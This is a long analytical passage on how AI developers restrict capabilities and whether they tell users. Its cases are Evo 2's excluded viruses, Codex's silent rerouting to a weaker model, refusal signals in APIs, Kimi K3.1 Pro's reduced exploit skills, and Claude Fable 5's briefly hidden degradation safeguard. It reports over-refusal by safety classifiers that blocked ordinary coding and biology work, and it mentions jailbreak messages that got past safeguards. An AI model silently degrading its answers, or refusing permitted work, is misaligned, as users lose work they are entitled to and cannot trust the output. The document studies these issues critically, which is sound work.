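Filtering the training data avoids the difficulty of erasing knowledge because the model is never shown it. One example is Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, and its partners. It learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, explains that the training data included viruses that infect bacteria but left out those that infect eukaryotes, the broad group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The team planned to release the model openly and did not want it to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

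The team checked the effect of excluding the viruses in three ways. First, they measured perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts each next letter of DNA. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts perfectly and 4 if it gives all four letters equal odds. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. Second, the model's scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects. Third, the team tried to make the model generate such proteins, and the results were "effectively random".

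The second check shows what an unsuspecting user would get. To judge a mutation, a user compares the probabilities that Evo 2 gives to the normal and altered sequences. *Beyond the Black Box* did this for variants of a human gene through an online service run by NVIDIA, which helped develop the model. The scores separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.797. A virologist who followed the same steps for a human virus would also get a score for each mutation, but it would not indicate the mutation's effect. This is silent degradation for anyone who doesn't know about the exclusion. A score near zero would work much like a silent zero, because it would suggest that the mutation is harmless.

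### Whether Evo 2's users are warned

Some of the documentation discloses the gap. The paper explains it, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) repeated the explanation when *Nature* published it in March. NVIDIA lists "Viruses of Eukaryotes excluded" in a table of the model's features. These standing notices are more useful than the general warning on the Ask Photos help page.

However, users can easily miss these disclosures. NVIDIA's entry appears under "Safety", where a scientist checking whether the model suits a project might not look. A copy of the *Evo 2* README opens by describing training data "from all domains of life" without mentioning the exclusion. The phrase is accurate, because biologists don't usually count viruses among the domains of life, but it doesn't show that the data include some viruses and exclude others. Arc Institute counts more than 88,000 downloads of the model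 from GitHub, and people who download software don't necessarily read the paper behind it.

People can also score and generate sequences on a web page called Evo Designer. Brixi and colleagues introduce it as a simple interface and mention no warning on it. Noting the exclusion beside the input box would do little harm, since it is already public and someone with bad intentions would learn nothing new.

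The wording would have to be exact. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, describes the excluded viruses as those that can infect human cells, but the exclusion is much wider. A plant scientist who relied on that description could reasonably assume that Evo 2 was trained on crop viruses, and would then trust meaningless scores.

Most users know what organism their sequence comes from, so a standing notice gives them what they need. The exception is users with unidentified genetic material from soil, water or an animal. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* notes that such sequencing has revealed a vast range of viruses, and that biosafety and technical problems have limited the use of models such as Evo in virology. For these users, the software could compare each sequence with a public virus database before scoring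 it. This check would work as a separated rejector, so Evo 2 itself would not need to recognise the excluded viruses. A warning triggered by high perplexity would be simpler, but it could also appear for harmless, unfamiliar organisms.

A notice should also not overstate what the filtering removed. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that Evo 2 retained some knowledge of the excluded viruses. A notice could accurately call the model "unreliable for viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi", but saying that it "contains no knowledge of these viruses" would falsely reassure overseers.

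### Separate tests for removal and abstention

RMU removed most of the knowledge but produced almost no refusals, while the model instructed to say "I don't know" refused every time but kept much of the knowledge. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a high refusal rate that the knowledge is gone, or assume that a model will abstain once the knowledge has been removed.

The two tests also need different standards of success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. A retrained model may still get some answers partly right, because it can infer them from the rest of its training data. A score of zero on the forget set is therefore not always the best result, and a model can reach it by refusing everything.

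If unlearning is judged by how closely the resulting model matches one retrained without the data, removal should not lead to abstention at all. Evo 2 was trained without the relevant data, and it produces uninformative scores and random sequences for the missing subject. An unlearning method that imitated retraining perfectly would have the same fault. A developer who wants the model to abstain explicitly has to add that behaviour, which makes the model less like the retrained one. This is a reason to report abstention and similarity to the retrained model separately instead of combining them in one score for "forgetting".

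Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing similar content. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the model might still draw something that resembles him by combining other things it has learned. A list of deleted files is therefore weak evidence that a capability is gone, and the overseer has to test the outputs as well.

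| What to check | How to test it | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge has gone | Force a choice, rotate the options, and try reworded questions, indirect questions and altered images | Accuracy close to guessing, or to a model trained without the data |
| The model says that it can't answer | Ask open questions, then ask again in other words | Refusals that hold over several rounds |
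| "I don't know" carries its meaning | Move the option around and swap in an irrelevant sentence | The model chooses "I don't know" much more often than the irrelevant sentence |
| The refusals are limited to the removed subject | Ask questions from the retain set | Few refusals |

Retraining a large model without the data is often too expensive, so an overseer may have only the guessing rate for comparison. That rate works for multiple-choice questions but gives no standard for open-ended ones, because nobody knows how much a model not trained on the data would have inferred.

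A visible refusal can carry risk even when a model passes the tests for abstention. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that a refusal can help a malicious user learn which requests are dangerous. This matters more for a refusal that singles out one fact than for a notice covering a whole subject, such as Evo 2's published exclusion.

Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training, or compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, brought back information that the model had apparently forgotten. A developer who updates or compresses an unlearned model therefore needs to repeat the removal tests. The developer can word the notice to users as "do not rely on this model for X", which will still be good advice after such changes, instead of "this model has no knowledge of X", which may become false.

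## Coding models with restricted cybersecurity skills

Language models that can find security flaws in software help both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them. Developers therefore restrict this skill, either by blocking requests at run time or by leaving relevant material out of the training data. When a company uses a restricted model to check its own code, the model may return an empty list of flaws, just as it would for clean code. Often no person reads the list, because another program uses it to decide whether to release the software.

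### An empty list in a release pipeline

Suppose a company checks each new version of its billing software for security flaws before release. A script sends the code to a language model, asks for a JSON list of any flaws, and releases the software if the list is empty. One version lets any customer open another customer's invoices, but the model's developer has restricted the model's ability to find such flaws.

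Under a silent zero, the model returns:

```
{"status": "complete", "findings": []}
```

The script counts zero findings and publishes the software.

The model might instead refuse in prose: "I can't help with finding vulnerabilities." A person would understand this, but the script can't parse it as JSON. If the script halts on unreadable replies, the release stops. But a programmer may have written the script to substitute an empty list, so that one garbled reply wouldn't hold up a release. The script then turns an explicit abstention into a silent negative before anyone sees it.

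A typed abstention puts the same message in a fixed field that a program can check:

```
{"status": "not_assessed", "reason": "cyber_restriction", "findings": []}
```

The list of findings is still empty, so the status field helps only if the script reads it. A stricter script would publish only when the status is "complete" and the list is empty.

| Model's output | Script that only counts findings | Script that also requires "complete" |
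|---|---|---|
| Silent zero | Publishes | Publishes |
| Prose refusal | Stops or publishes, depending on how it handles unreadable replies | Stops |
| Typed "not assessed" | Publishes | Stops |

The stricter script doesn't catch the silent zero because the model itself wrote "complete". Unlearned models often answer as if they still had the removed skill, so a status is more reliable if it comes from software outside the model, such as a run-time classifier. Each file should also have its own status, because if the classifier blocks 3 files out of 40, a single "complete" for the whole scan would hide the blocked files.

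### GPT-5.3-Codex and the switch to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

Two automatic monitors checked how people used it. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorted that material by risk. The "high risk dual use" category covered work useful for attack or defence, including "agentic vulnerability research", in which a model searches for flaws by itself. OpenAI listed several uses for the results, including sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

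The system card therefore disclosed the fallback on launch day. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an announcement from the same day, was more relevant to people who do security work. It warned that the safeguards might affect them while OpenAI adjusted its classifiers, but it did not mention rerouting. Its example of an ambiguous request was "find vulnerabilities in my code", which is almost exactly the request that the billing company's script sends.

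A week later, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on the forum Hacker News. The tool had suddenly become slower that afternoon and felt different, so the user switched on detailed logs. A record from 12 February listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. It also listed the status as "completed" and the error as "null", so the stricter script would have accepted the answer. According to a later comment in the thread, the problem had returned even after identity verification, which OpenAI offered as a way to keep access.

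In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a statement, apparently from the company, that it planned to add notices about the rerouting to all versions of Codex and direct people to verification. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI began rerouting people while at least some versions of Codex lacked these notices.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide that draws on OpenAI's April 2026 documentation, shows that the notices did arrive. It describes a message in the product as well as the model's name in the logs. It also reports that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, including those unrelated to security.

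An OpenAI help page described a more transparent design for the later GPT-5.6. Codex displayed a message while an extra check ran and could offer to retry the request with a faster, weaker model. The user decided whether to accept, and OpenAI promised on the page that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". A later version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits the retry option and the promise. It says that if the system can't provide a response safely, "the product may not return the content". OpenAI may have dropped the promise because it removed the control, so the change is not evidence that silent switching has resumed.

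### How much weaker was the substitute?

Rerouting without notice is silent degradation rather than a silent zero, but a security scan could still find fewer flaws. OpenAI's own tests give mixed evidence on how large the loss might be.

In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 passed 47%. This exaggerates the gap, because four scenarios with no recorded result for GPT-5.2 were counted as failures. On the 11 scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 and GPT-5.2 passed 7. GPT-5.2 did better when the security company Irregular tested both models on its own tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, succeeding 80% of the time compared with 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, which may explain some of the difference.

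These tests measure skill at attacking, and a model that is worse at breaking into a network might be nearly as good at reviewing code. They were also run under test conditions, whereas a rerouted user would get GPT-5.2 with its ordinary refusals. The results therefore don't show how many flaws rerouted users missed.

The four blank scenarios also show how a missing result can become a zero in an evaluation. When OpenAI judges whether a model is dangerous, it instead counts refusals as successes, so that the model does not appear less capable than it is. A company that relies on a model for protection should count each refused scan as a missed flaw until someone has checked the code another way.

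### Wrongly flagged users

OpenAI tested the slower monitor on a deliberately difficult set that included borderline requests and earlier attacks that had gone undetected. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged items that were high-risk or harmful.

| What the monitor checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

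Nearly two in three flagged prompts, and three in four flagged responses, belonged in neither category. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous requests, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work. In everyday use, precision could be higher because most harmless requests are easier to recognise, or lower because dangerous requests are much rarer. The figures don't measure the share of legitimate defensive requests that OpenAI blocked or rerouted.

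*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* cites complaints from people who were redesigning a user interface, preparing a machine-learning competition entry or building a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. On OpenAI's forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* describes ordinary web-page work. A developer in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* had been building a tool to export the company's own data, and asked how to continue without triggering the system again. These are the users' own accounts, and people whom OpenAI flagged correctly have less reason to post.

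The guide also lists common triggers, including code that handles logins, browser sessions and network protocols. Flaws in such code can be especially serious, so if the monitor's false alarms are concentrated there, a restriction removes scans where they are most needed.

### Did secrecy help against attackers?

In OpenAI's testing, the UK AI Security Institute took about 10 hours to develop a single message that, with retries, could get prohibited answers past the safeguards on a range of requests. This gives some support to the security argument for hiding a block, because it shows that persistent attackers can find wording that passes. The test didn't measure how much longer they would need if they couldn't see the block.

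In February, however, anyone who read the logs could see the substitute model's name. An attacker testing the limits had a strong reason to check them, while an ordinary developer had none until the tool began to feel slower. The missing notice therefore probably hid the switch better from defenders than from attackers.

### What programs receive from the APIs

Most automated scans use an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company currently handles suspicious requests to its most cyber-capable models. If a customer's traffic passes a threshold of suspicious activity, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access, and further requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can also get this error for a single request.

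This error is explicit abstention that a script can recognise, but it may arrive mid-stream, after the model has sent part of its answer. Suppose the billing script saves each finding as it arrives and stops a release only for serious ones. If the model reports two minor flaws before the error, the saved list looks like a complete scan that found nothing serious. The script should mark the scan as incomplete unless it receives the signal that the answer ended normally.

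OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation over one user's activity if the organisation doesn't label its traffic with an identifier for each end user. The documentation mentions a seven-day period, with an appeal for those who need access sooner. If the billing company's script skips a scan whenever the API returns an error, one colleague's flagged experiment could leave a week of releases unchecked.

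According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the API returns the code for a successful request and sets a field called `stop_reason` to "refusal". A second field gives a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. The explanation is an improvement, because Anthropic told developers in its 2025 documentation that no refusal message would be included. But when a customer submits many requests as a batch, the API lists each refused request as "succeeded". Anthropic warns that a customer who monitors only error rates won't notice refusals.

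| Event | What the program receives | How a careless script could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends access or blocks a request | An error with the code `cyber_policy` | As a temporary fault that it can skip |
| OpenAI blocks a streamed answer | Part of the answer, then the error | As a short but complete list |
| Anthropic's classifier intervenes | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | As a finished scan |
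| A Claude model declines in its own words | Ordinary text | As an unreadable reply, and then as an empty list |
| Codex rerouted a request in February 2026 | An ordinary answer, with the other model's name in the logs | As the chosen model's work |

An error is the safer default for a release pipeline, because a script whose programmer never considered refusals is more likely to stop on an error than on a success response. Anthropic's response gives more detail about the reason for the block, which helps a programmer whose script handles refusals. Neither company's typed signal covers a refusal the model writes as ordinary text, so a script still has to check the reply's format.

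Scripts that work with several companies' models must also handle varying labels for why a model stopped. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, lists "contentFiltered", "guardrailIntervened" and "refusal" as separate reasons, and allows for labels not on the list. A script that looks for known refusal labels will miss new ones, so it is safer to accept only "endTurn", the label for an answer that finished naturally, and treat every other ending as "not assessed".

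Anthropic also recommends automatically retrying refused requests on another of its models so that the user does not see a refusal. This may suit a chat application, but a security scan script should record which model answered, so that the company can decide whether a weaker model's empty list is enough to approve a release.

### The price of a stopped release

Each stop delays a release, and some stops will be false alarms. The condition for a worthwhile notice, *p* × *d* × *M* > *N*, applies here, where *N* is the harm from stopping a release and *M* is the harm from releasing a serious flaw. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the versions whose scans are blocked contain such a flaw, and a human reviewer finds 80% of these flaws after a stop. A hundred stops would then catch four flaws, so stopping is worthwhile if releasing one flaw does more harm than 25 stops.

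The break-even point depends on which scans the provider blocks, not on how often it blocks them. If the blocks fall mostly on login code and 10% of those versions have a serious flaw, the break-even point drops to 12.5 stops. If an account-wide restriction blocks every scan, including those of changes to fonts and colours, the share with a serious flaw might be 0.5%, which would raise the break-even point to 250 stops. A team that has to review such changes by hand for a week may well switch the rule off, much as clinicians stop reading alerts that are seldom useful.

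A second scanner can reduce the number of stops. The script could send a blocked scan to a conventional security tool or another company's model, and stop the release only if that scan also fails or finds a flaw. OpenAI's similar advice for AI agents that can take sensitive security actions is to review each action before it happens and "fail closed when review is unavailable", which means refusing to go ahead when a check can't run. For the billing company, that means not publishing.

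OpenAI also grants wider access to approved defenders, but each approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. A security engineer's approval for Codex therefore doesn't necessarily cover their employer's release script. The employer should send a test request from the script to find out, before the script has to check an urgent repair.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Run-time blocking works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the older Kimi K3 with much more training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the added training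 so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above its open rival to below it and doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at exploiting flaws than Kimi K3, so someone who upgrades will see an improvement and has little reason to suspect that Moonshot removed anything. Users never had the lost skill, which the model would otherwise have learned.

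No classifier fires when these cuts cause the model to fail, so nothing triggers a `cyber_policy` error or a "not assessed" status. The model returns whatever it found. Moonshot also can't restore the missing skill for verified defenders, whereas OpenAI can give them access by relaxing a monitor.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's announcement as a frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The test score doesn't measure how much defenders lose, because they mainly need to find and repair flaws, and the cuts may have affected those skills less. It is unclear whether Moonshot tells users which defensive tasks suffer.

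Exploits also have a defensive use, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A scanner could avoid false alarms by reporting a flaw only if the model can exploit it, but it would then omit any real flaw the model failed to exploit. If Moonshot's percentages carried over and the model spotted every flaw, the scanner would omit 19 of every 100 real flaws instead of 9 or 10, without reporting that the model had noticed them.

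A more detailed test could show whether K3.1 Pro now fails to find flaws or only fails to exploit them. The US standards agency NIST published how many tasks the older Kimi K3 completed up to each milestone in developing an exploit. Moonshot could publish the same breakdown for K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts. It could also plant known flaws in ordinary programs and ask both versions to find them. If the detection rates differed as much as the exploit scores do, about 210 planted flaws per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Users can't compare the two versions because Moonshot released only the one with the cuts.

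Until such results exist, a standing notice could state that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training and has not established how this affects the model's ability to find flaws. Companies that build products on the model would need to repeat the notice, since their customers may never see Moonshot's pages.

Users can do a simpler check by planting a few known flaws in the code they send for scanning. If the model normally finds each flaw 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will miss all of three planted flaws in only one scan in a thousand. The billing script could treat a scan that misses all three as "not assessed", whatever status the model reports. This would catch a scan that was completely blocked or silently returned no findings, but it would usually miss a switch to a weaker model. A substitute that found each planted flaw 70% of the time would still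 find at least one of the three in 97% of scans.

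## The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model that deliberately gave worse answers to certain requests without telling the people who made them. Within two days, after heavy criticism, the company switched to a visible restriction. It explained both why it had chosen not to tell users and why it changed that decision.

### Three visible restrictions and a hidden one

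Fable 5 came out on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions for a small group of vetted partners. In its launch post, Anthropic named three restricted subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Classifiers would detect such requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs." In its early data, requests were passed to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions.

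The post left out a fourth restriction, which appeared on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text. The restriction covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building their training systems or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less well, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

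According to the card, Anthropic could change the text of a request before the model read it, alter the model's internal activity as it answered, or add a small set of extra trained weights. The passage gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be. Fable 5 still wrote every answer, so the logs contained no substitute model's name, unlike when OpenAI rerouted requests.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguards could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. The share would be about 30% if the organisations together sent 0.1% of all traffic, but about 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1%.

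Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up rivals who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. The classifiers would also hold back companies willing to break those terms.

### A weaker answer instead of an empty one

Fable 5's hidden limit silently degraded its answers. These answers could still be useful, whereas a photo search without a "gorilla" label returns nothing. In both cases, the user is left unsure whether a poor result comes from the problem itself or from something the developer has done.

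Suppose an engineer asks the model to try out a new way of spreading training across many chips, and thinks there is a 50% chance the idea is sound. With its full ability, the model gets a sound idea working 80% of the time and never gets an unsound one working. If the attempt fails, the chance the idea is sound drops to 17%. Now suppose a hidden safeguard has halved the model's success rate to 40%. After a failure, the chance is still 38%, but the engineer believes it is 17% and may abandon a good idea. These figures are invented, but the error would occur whenever a user judged a weakened model by its usual success rate.

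The negative likelihood ratio in this example rises from 0.2 to 0.6, compared with 1 for a silent zero. A user who learns of a silent zero can ignore the result. A degraded answer is harder to discount because it contains some information, and the user doesn't know how much.

Weakening a model while it runs can also have unintended effects. Anthropic discloses in the system card that early prototypes of these safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase the company's measures of distress. If a similar fault had reached users, they would probably have mistaken it for an ordinary defect, since they did not know which answers the safeguards had affected.

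### Anthropic's reasons for hiding it

When Anthropic announced the reversal, it also defended its original choice, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. It argued that visible refusals help misusers learn where a safeguard's boundary is, so a visible safeguard has to cover a wider area to be robust. That wider coverage catches more harmless requests and takes longer to get right. Invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", the company wrote, so it could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

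This argument is stronger than the ones about offence or clutter because it concerns the quality of service honest users get. If Anthropic was right, hiding the safeguard meant that fewer honest users received a worse answer. The blogger thezvi opposed the hidden design but accepted that, judged purely by the model's outputs, it was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements.

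A later change to the cybersecurity safeguards shows the same trade-off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that stopped a recently reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", so that a minor evasion is unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

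If hiding works so well, it is odd that Anthropic did not also use it for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more immediate harm. One possible explanation is that falling back to an older model limits what a misuser can get, whereas a weakened answer from the stronger model might still contain something dangerous. Another is that Anthropic had a robust visible system ready for cybersecurity but not for the fourth subject, since it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch.

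Anthropic also has other ways to discourage probing. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company also charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks. At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), a blocked request of 100,000 tokens would cost about $1. An honest user might hardly notice this charge, but someone making thousands of attempts would. But people whom the classifier flags by mistake have to pay too.

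### Mistakes that users could not report

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after launch, Fable 5's biology classifier sent the question "What is protein?" to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. It isn't clear whether complaints led to the change, but users could see the mistake and complain about it. With a hidden safeguard, a user might have received a slightly worse explanation of protein and had nothing to report.

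Outsiders can also measure a visible safeguard. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 put harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and counted how often the classifier refused, with Opus 4.8 as a control. A hidden safeguard produces no refusals to count, so a tester would have to compare the quality of answers with and without it, and the public did not have a version without it. If the safeguard lowered the success rate on a set of tasks from 80% to 70%, the tester would need about 290 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

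Anthropic could have looked for false positives itself, and it gives this as another reason for keeping the traffic. But a reviewer reading a request for training code may not know whether it comes from a rival company or a university course. The claim of "very few false positives" rested on Anthropic's own judgement of such cases, and the users who could have corrected it did not know they were affected.

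A hidden safeguard can also expand without anyone outside the company noticing. Anthropic's examples of restricted work have changed since June. The original system card mentioned "pretraining pipelines", which prepare and run the first stage of a model's training. The current help page omits them and adds "kernel development for certain non-standard chips", meaning the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. Both lists are only examples, so they don't prove that the restrictions changed. If the restrictions did expand to cover this work, a chip programmer would now start seeing fallback notices. Under the original design, the programmer would only have found the model less helpful than before, which could have many causes.

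### Doubt among users who were not affected

The restriction affected 0.03% of traffic, but once people knew about it, anyone who got a disappointing answer about machine learning could suspect that Anthropic had weakened the answer. For thezvi, this was the decisive objection. He argued that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would be less disruptive than leaving a much larger group to worry about every odd result.

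A simple calculation supports him. Suppose honest users send 10,000 requests about machine learning. A hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 20 answers, while a visible one wrongly sends 200 requests to an older model. If the hidden safeguard leads users to spend one extra minute checking each answer, they lose 10,000 minutes. Each of the 200 visible fallbacks would have to take up 50 minutes to match that.

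The numbers are invented, and they leave out any difference in how well the two designs stop rivals, which is the main reason for hiding the safeguard. They also apply only if users know the safeguard exists. If Anthropic had kept it entirely secret, nobody would have spent time worrying about it, but the 20 people with weakened answers would have had no reason to check them. A later leak would probably have damaged trust far more than the system card did.

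Hidden limits can also distort research on the model. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, with the model's safeguards on.

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, the model hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Anthropic could publish that figure because each fallback left a record, so readers know that those trials did not measure Fable 5 alone. If a hidden safeguard had lowered a score on model-training tasks, outside testers would have had no such record.

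Even visible fallbacks caused trouble for testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the new model or a lesser one under the same name. A notice in a chat window does not help a test program that sends thousands of requests through the API. Anthropic's API can record a fallback in a field of the data it returns, but a program that does not check that field will record Opus's answers as Fable's.

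### Critics and defenders

The backlash began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

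Some critics objected to the restriction itself more than to its secrecy, and notifying users does not address that objection. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress.

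Few prominent people defended the secrecy. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, praised the model's performance and did not focus on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release "super exciting" but thought the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". He was complaining about false positives, which the hidden design was supposed to reduce.

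thezvi gave the fullest partial defence. He considered it legitimate for Anthropic to stop rivals from using its best model to build their own, and pointed out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways that users can't see. A chatbot's training does discourage many kinds of answer without notice, but someone who finds that a model writes dull love scenes can expect other people to find the same. Fable 5's safeguards depended on how a classifier judged each request, so a good answer to one question about training models did not guarantee a good answer to the next.

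### The reversal

Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. It announced that flagged requests about frontier model development would fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and that users would see this every time it happened. Programs that used the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that visible safeguards would be easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

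The company changed the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front, but it kept the restriction. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but wanted the company to drop the whole category. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted a spokesperson who also cited national security, saying the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve the performance of their chips.

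Hardly anyone had time to compare the two designs in use. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for an unrelated reason, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations in late June, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July. The hidden safeguards had operated for only a couple of days, too short a time to show how often they made mistakes or whether they hindered the rivals they were aimed at.

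### Notices on the newest models

When a classifier fires in one of Claude's apps, the user now sees a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The app then stays on the older model until the user switches back, so someone who overlooks the notice could keep getting weaker answers. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request or send it to another model.

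The notice matters more because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can trigger a fallback with a document they have not read closely. Without a notice, they would have little chance of working out why the answers got worse.

The rules vary by model. The table combines the help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

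| Model | Frontier model development | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Falls back to an Opus model | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to an Opus model |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Blocked |
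| Fable 5.2 | Not mentioned | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Not mentioned |

Anthropic says of the Opus models that "All fallbacks are transparent". In the API, a fallback happens only if the customer has set it up, so whether users of another company's product see a notice depends on that company.

Professionals whose work the classifiers block can sometimes get fuller access. Security specialists can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for models with fewer restrictions, and the company aims to decide within seven business days. Life scientists have a similar programme. Both depend on applicants knowing that a safeguard has blocked them, so neither would have helped a researcher who only received weaker answers.

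### Whether false positives fell

Anthropic reports the clearest improvement in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model while the company refined the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. That figure includes correct fallbacks, but the new classifier still covers dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so most of the requests it newly lets through are probably harmless.

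The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic introduced when Fable 5 returned in July produced more false positives on routine coding work. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On the help page for both models, Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity tasks.

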